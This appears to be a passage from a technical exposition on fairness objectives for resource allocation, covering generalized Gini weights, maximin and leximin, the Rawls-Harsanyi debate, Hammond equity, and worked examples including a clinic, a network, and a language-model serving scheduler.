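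Replacing two draws with $\delta$ draws gives a whole family of weights. The lowest of $\delta$ draws has rank $k$ or higher with probability $((n-k+1)/n)^\delta$, so it has exactly rank $k$ with probability

$$w_k = \frac{(n-k+1)^\delta - (n-k)^\delta}{n^\delta}.$$

This is the family from Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *A single-parameter generalization of the Gini indices of inequality*. The formula works for any $\delta \geq 1$, whole or not. For A = (1, 5, 12), B = (4, 5, 6) and C = (3, 3, 3) it gives these scores:

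| $\delta$ | Weights | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (mean) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 (Sen) | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 3.56 | 4.56 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 | 2.44 | 4.33 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.87, 0.13, 0.004 | 1.56 | 4.14 | 3 |
| $\to \infty$ (maximin) | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

From A to B, person 1 gains 3 and person 3 loses 6, so B scores higher when the lowest rank has more than twice the weight of the highest. The ratio of these weights reaches 2 at $\delta \approx 1.4$.

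### Weymark's axioms

Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, derived the weighted sum of sorted utilities from a few conditions on the welfare function. These include symmetry and continuity, as for alpha-fairness. The distinctive condition is a restricted kind of independence. If the utility vectors $u$, $v$ and $z$ all rank people in the same order, adding $z$ to both $u$ and $v$ must not change which is better.

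We can interpret $z$ as income from a second source. With Sen's weights, A scores 3.56 and B scores 4.56. If the second source pays (0, 2, 10), so that the person who already has the most gets the most, A becomes (1, 7, 22) and B becomes (4, 7, 16). Their scores rise to 5.33 and 6.33, so B is still ahead by 1.

If the second source pays (10, 2, 0) instead, A becomes (11, 7, 12) and B becomes (14, 7, 6). A now scores higher, 8.89 to 7.22, because the new income makes A more equal and B less equal. The axiom allows this reversal because (10, 2, 0) ranks people in the opposite order. Without the restriction to one ranking, independence would leave only the plain sum, by the same argument as when gains are comparable across people but levels are not.

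A short argument leads from this axiom to a weighted sum. By symmetry, we need to consider only sorted vectors. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are equally good.

1. If $u/2$ were better than $v/2$, adding $u/2$ to both would make $u$ better than $(u+v)/2$, and adding $v/2$ to both would make $(u+v)/2$ better than $v$. Then $u$ would be better than $v$, a contradiction. The reverse fails in the same way, so $u/2$ and $v/2$ are equally good.
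2. Adding $u/2$ to both shows that $u$ and the midpoint $(u+v)/2$ are equally good.
3. By continuity, every point on the line between $u$ and $v$ is as good as its ends, so the sets of equally good vectors are flat. Independence also makes them parallel, and a ranking with flat, parallel indifference sets is a weighted sum.

The other properties then depend on the weights. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, where the GGF combines the rewards of several users, list three:

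- Positive weights make the function monotone, because a gain raises at least one sorted utility and lowers none.
- Sorting makes it symmetric, because the weights attach to ranks and not to names.
- Falling weights make it satisfy the Pigou-Dalton condition. A small transfer $d$ from rank $k$ to a lower rank $j$ changes the score by $d\,(w_j - w_k)$, which is never negative.

A larger transfer can change the ranking, and the *running sums* $X_k = u_{(1)} + \dots + u_{(k)}$ cover that case. With $w_{n+1} = 0$, we can rewrite the score as

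$$W(u) = \sum_k (w_k - w_{k+1})\, X_k.$$

A Pigou-Dalton transfer never lowers a running sum, and every coefficient is nonnegative because the weights fall. With Sen's weights, the coefficients are 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. A's running sums are 1, 6 and 18, so its value is 32/9, or 3.56, as before. *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) describes Sen's measure as twice the area under the generalized Lorenz curve, which plots the running sums divided by $n$ instead of by the total.

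The rewritten form also makes it easier to choose weights. Someone who cares about the worst-off quarter of users and about the total can put weight on those two running sums alone, as Do and Usunier do in some of their experiments. They also show that on a convex feasible set, varying the weights reaches every outcome in which no running sum can be raised without lowering another, which varying $\alpha$ does not do in general. However, the generalized Gini function is not separable, because the weight on each user's utility depends on how that user ranks against the others.

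### Two ways to compute it

Sorting inside an objective looks awkward for a solver, but falling weights allow us to avoid it. Assign the weights to people in every possible way, and take the lowest result:

$$W(u) = \min_{\sigma} \sum_i w_{\sigma(i)}\, u_i,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all assignments. If a larger weight sits on a better-off person, swapping it with the smaller weight of a worse-off person lowers the sum, so the minimum puts the largest weight on the lowest utility. For A with weights in ninths, the six assignments give 32, 40, 46, 62, 68 and 76, and the sorted one gives 32. The formula also shows that the GGF is concave, since the minimum of several linear functions always is.

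Each assignment supplies one linear constraint, but ten people already have 3.6 million assignments. Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, therefore generate these constraints only as the solver needs them. Their second method builds a compact linear program from the running sums. For any threshold $r$, consider

$$k r - \sum_i \max(r - u_i,\, 0).$$

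Raising the threshold $r$ slightly adds $k$ times the increase and subtracts the increase once for each person below $r$, so the expression stops rising when $k$ people are below $r$. Its maximum is at $r = u_{(k)}$, where it equals $X_k$. For A with $k = 2$, $r = 5$ gives $10 - 4 = 6$, which is $1 + 5$.

Putting one threshold $r_k$ for each $k$ into the objective, with variables $d_{ik}$ for the shortfalls, gives

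$$\max \sum_k (w_k - w_{k+1})\Bigl(k r_k - \sum_i d_{ik}\Bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{ik} \geq r_k - u_i,\;\; d_{ik} \geq 0,\;\; u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

If the feasible set has linear constraints, this is a linear program with $n^2 + n$ extra variables. The formulation works only if the weights fall. If they rose somewhere, a coefficient would be negative and a bad threshold would improve the objective, so such cases need binary variables. If the allocation itself consists of binary decisions, the problem can be hard even with two people and falling weights.

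Chassein and Goerigk, in *Alternative Formulations for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Objective*, found a smaller program with only $2n$ extra variables:

$$\max \sum_k \alpha_k + \sum_i \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_k + \beta_i \leq w_k u_i \text{ for all } k, i.$$

The total of any values that meet these constraints is at most the weighted sum under every assignment, and by linear programming duality the largest such total equals the minimum weighted sum. For A, $\alpha = (5, 3, -7)$ and $\beta = (0, 12, 19)$, in ninths, meet all nine constraints and add up to 32. On random portfolio problems with 100 objectives and 100 decision variables, the average solution time fell from 10.6 seconds to 1.1 seconds. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) uses the same constraints for allocation over time.

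Suppose a clinic has 12 hours for three patients, and one unit of benefit takes 1 hour for patient 1, 2 hours for patient 2 and 4 hours for patient 3. The constraint is

$$u_1 + 2u_2 + 4u_3 \leq 12.$$

A patient who takes less time should get at least as much benefit as one who takes more, since swapping their benefits would otherwise save hours. So $u_1 \geq u_2 \geq u_3 \geq 0$, and within this ranking the objective is linear, so some corner of the region is optimal. Apart from treating nobody, the corners give equal benefits to the first one, two or three patients. With Sen's weights they score as follows:

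| Utilities | Running sums | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (12, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 12 | 1.33 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0, 4, 8 | 1.78 |
| (1.71, 1.71, 1.71) | 1.71, 3.43, 5.14 | 1.71 |

The clinic treats patients 1 and 2 and leaves patient 3 with nothing. Once $\delta$ exceeds 2.09, it switches abruptly to giving all three patients equal benefits.

### Only rank sets the weight

The clinic's plan illustrates a common objection to the generalized Gini function, which gives the worst-off person the same weight whether they are slightly or far behind. Under alpha-fairness with any $\alpha > 0$, the marginal weight on patient 3 grows without limit as their benefit approaches zero, so the optimum never leaves that patient at zero.

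The difference in rank between two people also depends on how many others are between them. Under Sen's measure, a small transfer of $d$ to someone $m$ ranks lower raises the score by $2dm/n^2$. Suppose one person in a group of 100 has a utility of 1, another has 5, and the other 98 are spread evenly between 10 and 11. Moving 0.001 from the top person to the person at 10 crosses 97 ranks, so it raises the score 97 times as much as moving 0.001 from the person at 5 to the person at 1, which few people would defend as a judgment about need.

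The GGF score falls in proportion to the size of the gaps. One advantage of this constant rate is that the function works on scales without a meaningful zero.

Errors in the utilities also have a limited effect on the GGF. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) studies decision makers who must learn how much each person benefits while they allocate resources, such as a school district assigning tutoring slots. It shows that if every utility estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the GGF is off by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights. For the power means behind alpha-fairness, the paper's bound is $\varepsilon$ times the ratio of the highest possible utility to the lowest, which is large when someone's utility may be very low.

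An analyst who thinks the size of a shortfall should matter more can transform the utilities before applying the weights:

$$W(u) = \sum_k w_k\, \phi(u_{(k)}),$$

with a concave function $\phi$. In the clinic, taking square roots first changes the optimal plan from (4, 4, 0) to about (1.84, 1.84, 1.62). Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, defends a class of this kind because it can respond to both relative inequality and poverty. It gives up the freedom to move the zero, so this repair suits utilities with a natural zero.

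### Weights for a group that changes size

Weymark's axioms apply to a fixed number of people. They allow weights of 3 : 2 : 1 for three people and any other decreasing weights for four, so an organization whose membership changes needs a rule that connects the weights for different group sizes.

The obvious rule of using weights $n, n-1, \dots, 1$ for every $n$ can reverse a ranking when each person is duplicated, even though the distribution has not changed. For three people, it ranks (2, 5, 13) above (4, 5, 6), by 29 to 28. With an identical copy of each person added, the weights run from 6 down to 1, and the doubled vectors score 96 and 97.

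The Donaldson-Weymark family avoids this. Its weights depend only on the fraction of the group at or above each rank, so two copies of a person together have the same weight as the original. For six people, Sen's weights are 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, each divided by 36. Adding them in pairs gives 20/36, 12/36 and 4/36, which are the three-person weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Before normalization, Sen's weights for a group of any size are 1 for the best-off person, 3 for the next, 5 for the next, and so on. Fixing $\delta$ in advance therefore settles the weights for every $n$, but it restricts the choice to a narrower family.

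### Kinks

The GGF has a kink wherever two people's utilities are equal, because they swap weights when their utilities cross. Fair optima often lie at these kinks. A linear program handles them without difficulty, but gradient-based methods can stall there.

Do and Usunier faced this problem in recommender systems with up to 15,000 users and items, where the linear program would be too large. They replace the GGF with a smooth approximation called its Moreau envelope:

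$$W_\beta(u) = \max_{v}\; W(v) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\lVert u - v \rVert^2.$$

The smoothed score exceeds the true score by at most $\beta \lVert w \rVert^2/2$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a closer but less smooth approximation. With two people and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the worse-off person's weight rises gradually from 1/2 at a tie to 2/3 once the gap between them reaches $\beta/3$. For $n$ people, computing the smoothed weights takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, about as many as sorting.

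In their tests, a method that picks one of the possible slopes at each kink got stuck below the optimum on music data with about 2,000 users. On larger movie data it reached the optimum, but more slowly than the smoothed version with a well-chosen $\beta$. The smoothed version has a weaker guarantee than a smooth objective such as alpha-fairness with utilities bounded away from zero. Its guaranteed error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of iterations, rather than to the number of iterations itself.

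## Maximin and leximin

Maximin scores an allocation only by its lowest utility. It is the limit of alpha-fairness as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, and of the generalized Gini function as all the weight moves to the lowest rank. Chen and Hooker describe it as the standard criterion for sharing bandwidth among competing services. It is appealing partly because it is easy to compute. A solver maximizes a new variable $t$ subject to $t \leq u_i$ for every person, which is a linear program if the feasible set has linear constraints.

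The allocations (1, 1, 1) and (1, 9, 9) both score 1 under maximin, so a solver may return either, although two people are far better off under (1, 9, 9) and nobody is worse off. Such ties matter most when one person's utility is low whatever the decision maker does. If no treatment can help one of a hospital's patients, that patient may have the lowest utility under every plan, and maximin then gives no guidance on how to treat the others.

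*Leximin* breaks the ties by moving up the ranking. Sort both vectors from lowest to highest and find the first rank $m$ at which they differ. The vector with the higher entry at that rank is better:

$$u_{(k)} = v_{(k)} \text{ for all } k < m, \qquad u_{(m)} > v_{(m)}.$$

Leximin ranks (1, 9, 9) above (1, 1, 1) because they tie at the lowest rank and 9 beats 1 at the second. Two vectors tie only if they contain the same numbers in some order, so leximin satisfies strong Pareto. Unlike maximin, it is also separable. For example, both rules prefer (2, 3) to (1, 9). If we add a third person who has 0 in either case, maximin becomes indifferent, while leximin still prefers (2, 3, 0) to (1, 9, 0).

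### Finding the leximin allocation

The simplest procedure raises everyone's utility at the same speed until a constraint stops someone, holds that person there, and keeps raising the rest. Suppose two network links have capacities of 4 and 10. Connection 1 crosses both links, connection 2 crosses only the smaller one, and connection 3 crosses only the larger one. All three rates rise together to 2, when the smaller link is full and connections 1 and 2 stop. Connection 3 continues until the larger link is full, which gives (2, 2, 8). A program that maximizes only the lowest rate could stop at (2, 2, 2).

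When everyone draws on one common stock, everyone's utility stops rising at the same time. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021) study this case in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, using medical supplies in the COVID-19 pandemic. A state's utility is its fill rate, the fraction of its request that it receives. If three states request 100, 300 and 600 ventilators and 500 are available, maximin gives each state half of its request.

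The agency has to answer each request before it sees the next. Manshadi and colleagues' rule divides the remaining stock in proportion to the current request and the expected total of later ones. In the example, the first state still gets 50. If the second state then asks for 500 instead of the expected 300, its fill rate is 450/1,100, or 41%, and the third state also gets 41%. An agency that had promised everyone 50% would have only 200 ventilators left for the third state, a fill rate of 33%. With perfect foresight, all three would have received 42%. They prove that no rule has a better worst-case guarantee for a given number of recipients and a given ratio of expected demand to supply, although a fixed promise can do better when total demand varies little.

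In most other problems, raising one person's utility means rearranging what others get, and a sequence of optimizations does the work:

1. Maximize $t$ subject to everyone having at least $t$.
2. Find the people who are stuck, meaning that they cannot rise above $t$ unless someone else falls below it, and fix their utilities at $t$.
3. Repeat with everyone else until nobody is left.

For a linear program, step 2 takes almost no extra computation. The solver returns a dual value for each constraint $t \leq u_i$. These values add up to 1, and anyone with a positive value is stuck. In the network, the values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so connections 1 and 2 are stuck. Each round fixes at least one person, so $n$ people need at most $n$ linear programs.

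The method needs a convex feasible set. Suppose the only options are (2, 6, 3) and (3, 2, 9). The best minimum is 2, but each person can get more than 2 under one of the options while the others get at least 2, so nobody is stuck at 2 and step 2 fails. With a convex set this can't happen, because the average of the two options, (2.5, 4, 6), would also be feasible and would have a higher minimum. For yes-or-no decisions, we can instead maximize the lowest utility, then the sum of the two lowest with the lowest held at its best value, and so on. Both options have a lowest utility of 2 and a sum of 5 for the two lowest, so we choose (3, 2, 9) because its total is higher, 14 against 11.

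### Rawls's difference principle

Maximin is often named after John Rawls, but his *difference principle* is narrower than a general rule for dividing things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, it covers inequalities in what Rawls called primary goods, such as income, wealth and positions of authority. It requires a society to choose the feasible economic system under which the least advantaged class does best. That system must also protect equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, which take priority. As *The two principles of justice (in justice as fairness)* explains, Rawls's principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions taken together.

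Rawls also had a version of his principle that handles ties. According to Shenoy and Martin, it compares representative members of each class, starting with the worst-off and moving up whenever the classes below are equally well off. His full principle is therefore closer to leximin than to maximin, but it applies to classes rather than individuals. An engineer who maximizes the lowest connection speed uses the maximin formula, but Rawls's arguments about institutions don't automatically support that use.

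### Harsanyi's criticism and Rawls's reply

Rawls argued for his principles by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same device in the 1950s and thought it powerful, but he disagreed with Rawls's view that these people would choose by looking at the worst thing that could happen to them.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives the example of someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane could crash, so a person who judges each choice by its worst outcome must take the dull job, however safe flying is. Harsanyi instead proposes that people maximize expected utility, assuming they have an equal chance of ending up in any position, which would lead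 them to choose the society with the highest average utility.

Other examples concern distribution. Suppose a society has some money left over that it cannot split. It can pay for advanced mathematics lessons for a gifted person who badly wants them, or for training that would slightly help a person with a severe intellectual disability. With made-up numbers, the utilities might be (80, 20) with the lessons and (50, 20.1) with the training. Maximin picks the training, and would still do so if a thousand gifted people each lost 30. Harsanyi objects that under maximin no loss to others, however large, can outweigh the smallest gain to the worst-off person. The objection extends to alpha-fairness, which picks the training in the two-person version once $\alpha$ is above about 5.1, though its choice depends on the numbers.

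Harsanyi's best-known example is weaker than this one. Two patients have pneumonia and there is one dose of antibiotic. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle gives the dose to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate. If utility is remaining years of life and an untreated patient dies at once, the options might be (40, 0) and (0, 0.5). The minimum is 0 in both, so maximin is indifferent, and leximin treats the otherwise healthy patient. Harsanyi's conclusion holds only if utility is measured so that the cancer patient would be worse off untreated than the other patient would be.

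Rawls saw these criticisms before they were published and answered them in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974). He distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and tried to defend the first without relying on the second. If this defense works, the example of the flight to Chicago is irrelevant. He answered the examples about patients and students by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which is not meant for how a doctor treats patients.

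In a postscript, Harsanyi objected that scale does not determine which principles apply. A country faces the same question when it decides whether to spend its medical budget on the patients who would benefit most or on the most hopelessly ill, a choice that affects hundreds of thousands of people. If small cases did follow different principles from large ones, someone would also have to specify the number of people at which the principles change. Harsanyi accepted that maximin can be a useful approximation in work on taxation, because it needs fewer comparisons between people.

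Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed more about moral ideals than about decision theory, with Rawls modeling autonomy and reciprocity and Harsanyi modeling impersonality. Rawls replied to Harsanyi that maximin does not apply to hospitals and universities. A hospital that wants to use maximin as its objective therefore needs a different argument for it, and has to accept the trade-offs that Harsanyi describes.

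### Hammond's equity axiom

Such an argument exists, and it starts with two people. Suppose person $i$ is worse off than person $j$ in both $x$ and $y$, and everyone else has the same in both. Going from $y$ to $x$, person $i$ gains and person $j$ loses but stays ahead:

$$y_i < x_i < x_j < y_j.$$

*Hammond equity* requires $x$ to be at least as good as $y$ when the two differ only in that a worse-off person $i$ has more in $x$, a better-off person $j$ has less, and $i$ still has less than $j$. The Pigou-Dalton condition also requires $i$ to gain exactly as much as $j$ loses, as the definitions in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) show. Without that requirement, Hammond equity also ranks (2, 3) at least as high as (1, 9), although one person loses 6 and the other gains only 1. The economist Peter Hammond introduced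 it in 1976, and *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) traces it to a weaker axiom that Amartya Sen proposed in 1973.

Leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, strong Pareto and symmetry. To prove this for two people, we first sort both vectors, which symmetry allows. Suppose leximin ranks $u$ above $v$.

- If $u$ is at least as high as $v$ at both ranks, $u$ is better by strong Pareto.
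- Otherwise $u$ has the higher minimum and the lower maximum. Pick an $x$ with $v_{(1)} < x_1 < x_2 < v_{(2)}$ that is slightly below $u$ at both ranks. By Hammond equity, $x$ is at least as good as $v$, and by strong Pareto, $u$ is better than $x$. So $u$ is better than $v$.

With $v = (1, 9)$ and $u = (2, 2)$, for example, $x$ can be (1.8, 1.9).

Larger groups need more steps of the same kind. To show that (2, 3, 3) must beat (1, 9, 9), we split the first person's gain into parts and set that person against the others one at a time:

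$$(1, 9, 9) \to (1.3,\, 2.8,\, 9) \to (1.6,\, 2.8,\, 2.9) \to (2, 3, 3).$$

The first two steps follow from Hammond equity and the last from strong Pareto. With a million others, the gain splits into a million parts and the conclusion is the same. Hammond (1979), in *Equity in Two Person Situations*, states the general point that if a society settles every two-person conflict by a given standard of equity, it ends up applying that standard to everyone. Many people would favor the worse-off of two people in a close contest, but would be surprised to find that they had agreed to let one person outweigh everybody else. Weakening the axiom may not avoid this result, since Tungodden, in *Hammond Equity*, derives leximin from a much weaker condition on two people.

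d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, reach leximin by another route. Assume that we can compare only levels of utility, that strong Pareto and symmetry hold, and that unaffected people have no influence. The sizes of gains and losses then carry no information, so in every two-person conflict of the kind above, either the worse-off person always wins or the better-off person always does. The second possibility leads to *leximax*, which gives absolute priority to the best-off, and a minimal condition of equity rules it out. The argument is only as good as its assumption about information. Someone who can tell that a loss of 6 is larger than a gain of 1 has no reason to accept an axiom that forbids using that fact.

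### A ranking that no score can represent

Leximin is not continuous. It ranks (1, 9, 9) above (1, 2, 2), but raising the lowest entry of (1, 2, 2) by 0.001 reverses the ranking, because (1.001, 2, 2) has the higher minimum. Maximin is continuous, and the same change only turns a tie into a difference of 0.001 between the minimums.

No function $W$ can reproduce the leximin ranking by giving each vector a number. For each real number $x$, leximin ranks $(x, x+2)$ above $(x, x+1)$, so there would have to be a gap between their scores. A larger $x$ gives both vectors a higher minimum, so its gap would lie entirely above the gap for a smaller $x$. Each gap would then contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

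If utilities are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, a generalized Gini function can represent leximin as a single score by giving each rank $M+1$ times the weight of the rank above it. For ten people rated from 0 to 100, the largest weight is about $10^{18}$ times the smallest. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so rounding would erase the highest utilities, and solving the sequence of programs is safer.

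The jumps also make leximin sensitive to measurement error. One fix is to treat utilities within some tolerance as equal, but this can produce a cycle. With a tolerance of 0.1, (1.00, 10) beats (1.08, 6), which beats (1.16, 2), because the lowest entries count as tied each time. Yet (1.16, 2) beats (1.00, 10), because 1.16 and 1.00 differ by more than 0.1. Rounding every utility to a fixed grid before comparing avoids cycles, though two nearly identical values can still round to different values.

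### Leximin in a language-model scheduler

Leximin is useful when the minimum doesn't distinguish between allocations, as in a recent system for datacenters. Datacenters can buy electricity a day ahead, in a fixed amount for each hour. *eFAIR* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheduler that shares such an hourly budget among requests to a language model.

A request's utility is its *normalized throughput*. This is the number of tokens (word fragments) it receives per second since it arrived, divided by the speed it would have if served alone and by a weight for the service level it is entitled to. Suppose three requests each get 20 tokens per second. If they would get 100, 50 and 50 when served alone, and their weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, their utilities are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.27. The stated objective is to achieve the leximin-best vector of utilities that the hour's electricity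 allows.

The scheduler doesn't solve that problem, since it can't know which requests will arrive. It aims at a common target of 0.6 for everyone, in three parts:

- The dispatcher groups requests into batches. Requests with a higher weight go first only if the ordinary requests on the same machine have reached the target and are doing no worse than the typical high-weight request.
- The budget allocator subtracts the electricity already spent or promised and divides the rest between current requests and those it expects later in the hour.
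- The frequency selector runs each batch at the cheapest processor speed that should bring all its members to the target. Any surplus goes to speeding up high-weight requests.

Peng and colleagues replayed one hour of recorded traffic on Nvidia H20 chips (35,597 requests) and another on H200 chips (60,686 requests). They compared eFAIR with three other schedulers under the same budgets. vLLM packs requests together for speed, Weighted VTC balances the service each client has received over time, and EcoInfer lowers processor speeds to save energy.

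| Chips | Scheduler | Lowest utility | Requests with zero | 10th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | eFAIR | 0 | 6 | 0.630 |
| H20 | vLLM | 0 | 7 | 0.478 |
| H20 | Weighted VTC | 0 | 7 | 0.481 |
| H20 | EcoInfer | 0 | 13 | 0.315 |
| H200 | eFAIR | 0 | 4 | 0.600 |
| H200 | vLLM | 0 | 5 | 0.464 |
| H200 | Weighted VTC | 0 | 5 | 0.469 |
| H200 | EcoInfer | 0 | 10 | 0.202 |

Every scheduler has a minimum of zero, because some requests that arrived in about the last second produced no output before the hour ended. Maximin therefore ranks all four as equal. Leximin skips the tied zeros and ranks eFAIR first on both types of chip. On the H20 chips, the first difference is at the seventh-lowest request, which has 0.154 under eFAIR and zero under the others. On the H200 chips, it is at the fifth-lowest, which has 0.016 under eFAIR and zero under the others.

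The H200 result also shows that a leximin ranking can depend on very little evidence. One request out of 60,686 decides it, and that request got less than 2% of the speed it was entitled to. vLLM has higher utilities from the 6th to the 115th lowest, and leximin would have ranked eFAIR first even if vLLM had been better at every remaining rank. The tenth percentile is better evidence for eFAIR. It is 28% to 31% higher than the best competitor's, although on the H200 chips eFAIR also used about 3% more electricity than vLLM and Weighted VTC. Leaving out requests that arrived too late for any scheduler to answer would make the leximin comparison more informative.

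The weights in the utility also affect which requests count as badly served. Under an earlier version of the scheduler on the H20 chips, the tenth percentile was 0.68 for ordinary requests and 0.55 for requests with a weight of 1.5. The high-weight requests looked worse off, but their tenth percentile before division by the weight was 0.83, so they were already getting a larger share of their standalone speed than ordinary requests. The current version raised their tenth percentile to 0.64 and lowered that of ordinary requests to 0.62. On the H200 chips, the tenth percentile for ordinary requests fell by 19%.

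## One allocation problem solved under all four objectives

A small network shows how much the allocations under the four objectives can differ. Two links each have a capacity of 1. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries its own short flow. The utility of a flow is its rate. Mo and Walrand note that on a single link, maximizing the sum of any strictly concave function of the rates gives an equal split. The choice of function matters only when there is a second bottleneck.

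If the long flow gets $t$, each short flow can have whatever remains on its link:

$$u = (t,\; 1-t,\; 1-t), \qquad \text{total} = 2 - t.$$

Each unit given to the long flow takes one from each short flow, so it lowers the total by 1. All values of $t$ from 0 to 1 are Pareto-efficient, but we can ignore those above 1/2. For example, $t = 0.6$ gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and $t = 0.4$ gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.6). After sorting, the two vectors differ only at the middle rank, which is 0.4 for $t = 0.6$ and 0.6 for $t = 0.4$, so no symmetric monotone function gives $t = 0.6$ a higher value.

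### The solutions

The sum is largest at $t = 0$, where the long flow gets nothing and the total is 2. Maximin gives $t = 1/2$ and a total of 1.5, because two flows share each link and cannot both have more than half of it. Only one allocation gives every flow at least 1/2, so leximin gives the same allocation.

Alpha-fairness balances the gain to the long flow against the losses to the two short ones:

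$$t^{-\alpha} = 2\,(1-t)^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{1/\alpha}}.$$

This is 1/3 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.414 at $\alpha = 2$.

Under the generalized Gini function, the long flow has the lowest rate and therefore the weight $w_1$, and the short flows share the other two ranks. The score is

$$w_1 t + (w_2 + w_3)(1 - t).$$

This is linear in $t$. If $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$, it rises up to the optimum at $t = 1/2$, and if $w_1 < w_2 + w_3$, it falls, so the optimum is $t = 0$. Sen's weights, 5 : 3 : 1, give $t = 1/2$. With weights of 3 : 2 : 1, every $t$ from 0 to 1/2 is optimal, and a solver may return any of them.

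For the coefficient of variation, we need the standard deviation, which is $\frac{\sqrt 2}{3}(1 - 2t)$. The penalty form is then

$$\bar u - \lambda\sigma = \frac{2-t}{3} - \lambda\,\frac{\sqrt 2}{3}\,(1-2t),$$

another straight line. It slopes downward when $\lambda$ is below $1/(2\sqrt 2) \approx 0.354$ and upward when $\lambda$ is above it, so the long flow's rate jumps from 0 to 1/2 at that value. Minimizing the CV alone accepts any equal vector, including (0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Multiplying the mean by Jain's index gives an intermediate solution, the positive root of $3t^2 + 4t - 2 = 0$, which is 0.387.

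| Objective | Long flow's rate (the minimum) | Total | CV | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Generalized Gini, $w_1 < w_2 + w_3$ | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Mean minus $\lambda\sigma$, $\lambda < 0.354$ | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.200 | 1.80 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.333 | 1.67 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Mean times Jain's index | 0.387 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
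| Alpha-fairness, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.414 | 1.59 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Generalized Gini, $w_1 > w_2 + w_3$ | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean minus $\lambda\sigma$, $\lambda > 0.354$ | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin and leximin | 0.500 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest CV | any, up to 0.500 | up to 1.50 | 0 | 0 |

Mo and Walrand call the question of which allocation is fair in this network a matter of controversy. Maximin gives every flow the same rate, 1/2, which looks fair if we count what each flow receives. But the long flow crosses both links, so it uses twice as much capacity as a short flow. Proportional fairness ($\alpha = 1$) instead equalizes the capacity each flow uses. The long flow takes 1/3 of each link, or 2/3 in total, and each short flow takes 2/3 of its one link.

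### Why some solutions jump

Along the efficient allocations, each additional unit for the long flow takes one unit from each short flow. Whether the solution moves smoothly depends on whether the objective's relative weighting of an extra unit for the long flow and for the short flows changes from one efficient allocation to another.

Under alpha-fairness, a unit for the long flow counts $\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^{\alpha}$ times as much as a unit for a short flow. This ratio falls from infinity at $t = 0$ to 1 at $t = 1/2$, so it equals 2 at exactly one point in between. That point is an *interior solution*, and it shifts gradually as $\alpha$ changes. Most of the shift happens at low $\alpha$. The long flow's rate rises from 0.001 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.333 at $\alpha = 1$, but only from 0.414 at $\alpha = 2$ to 0.483 at $\alpha = 10$.

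Under the generalized Gini function, the ratio is $w_1/(w_2 + w_3)$ however far behind the long flow is, so the trade is worth making either until the rates are equal or not at all. The optimum is therefore a *corner solution* at $t = 0$ or the kink where the rates are equal, and no choice of weights singles out a point in between. Do and Usunier show that varying the weights reaches every outcome in which no running sum can rise without another falling. All the allocations here qualify, because the running sums are $t$, 1 and $2 - t$, but the weights reach the intermediate ones only in the sense that all the allocations tie when $w_1 = w_2 + w_3$.

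The jump also depends on the shape of the feasible set. Suppose the flows on a link interfere with each other, so that rates $t$ and $s$ are feasible when $t^2 + s^2 \leq 1$. Each equal increase in the long flow's rate then reduces the short flows' rates by more than the last. With $w_1 = 0.4$ and weights that add up to 1, the generalized Gini function gives the long flow 0.55 and the short flows 0.83. As $w_1$ rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the long flow's rate increases smoothly from 0.45 to 0.71.

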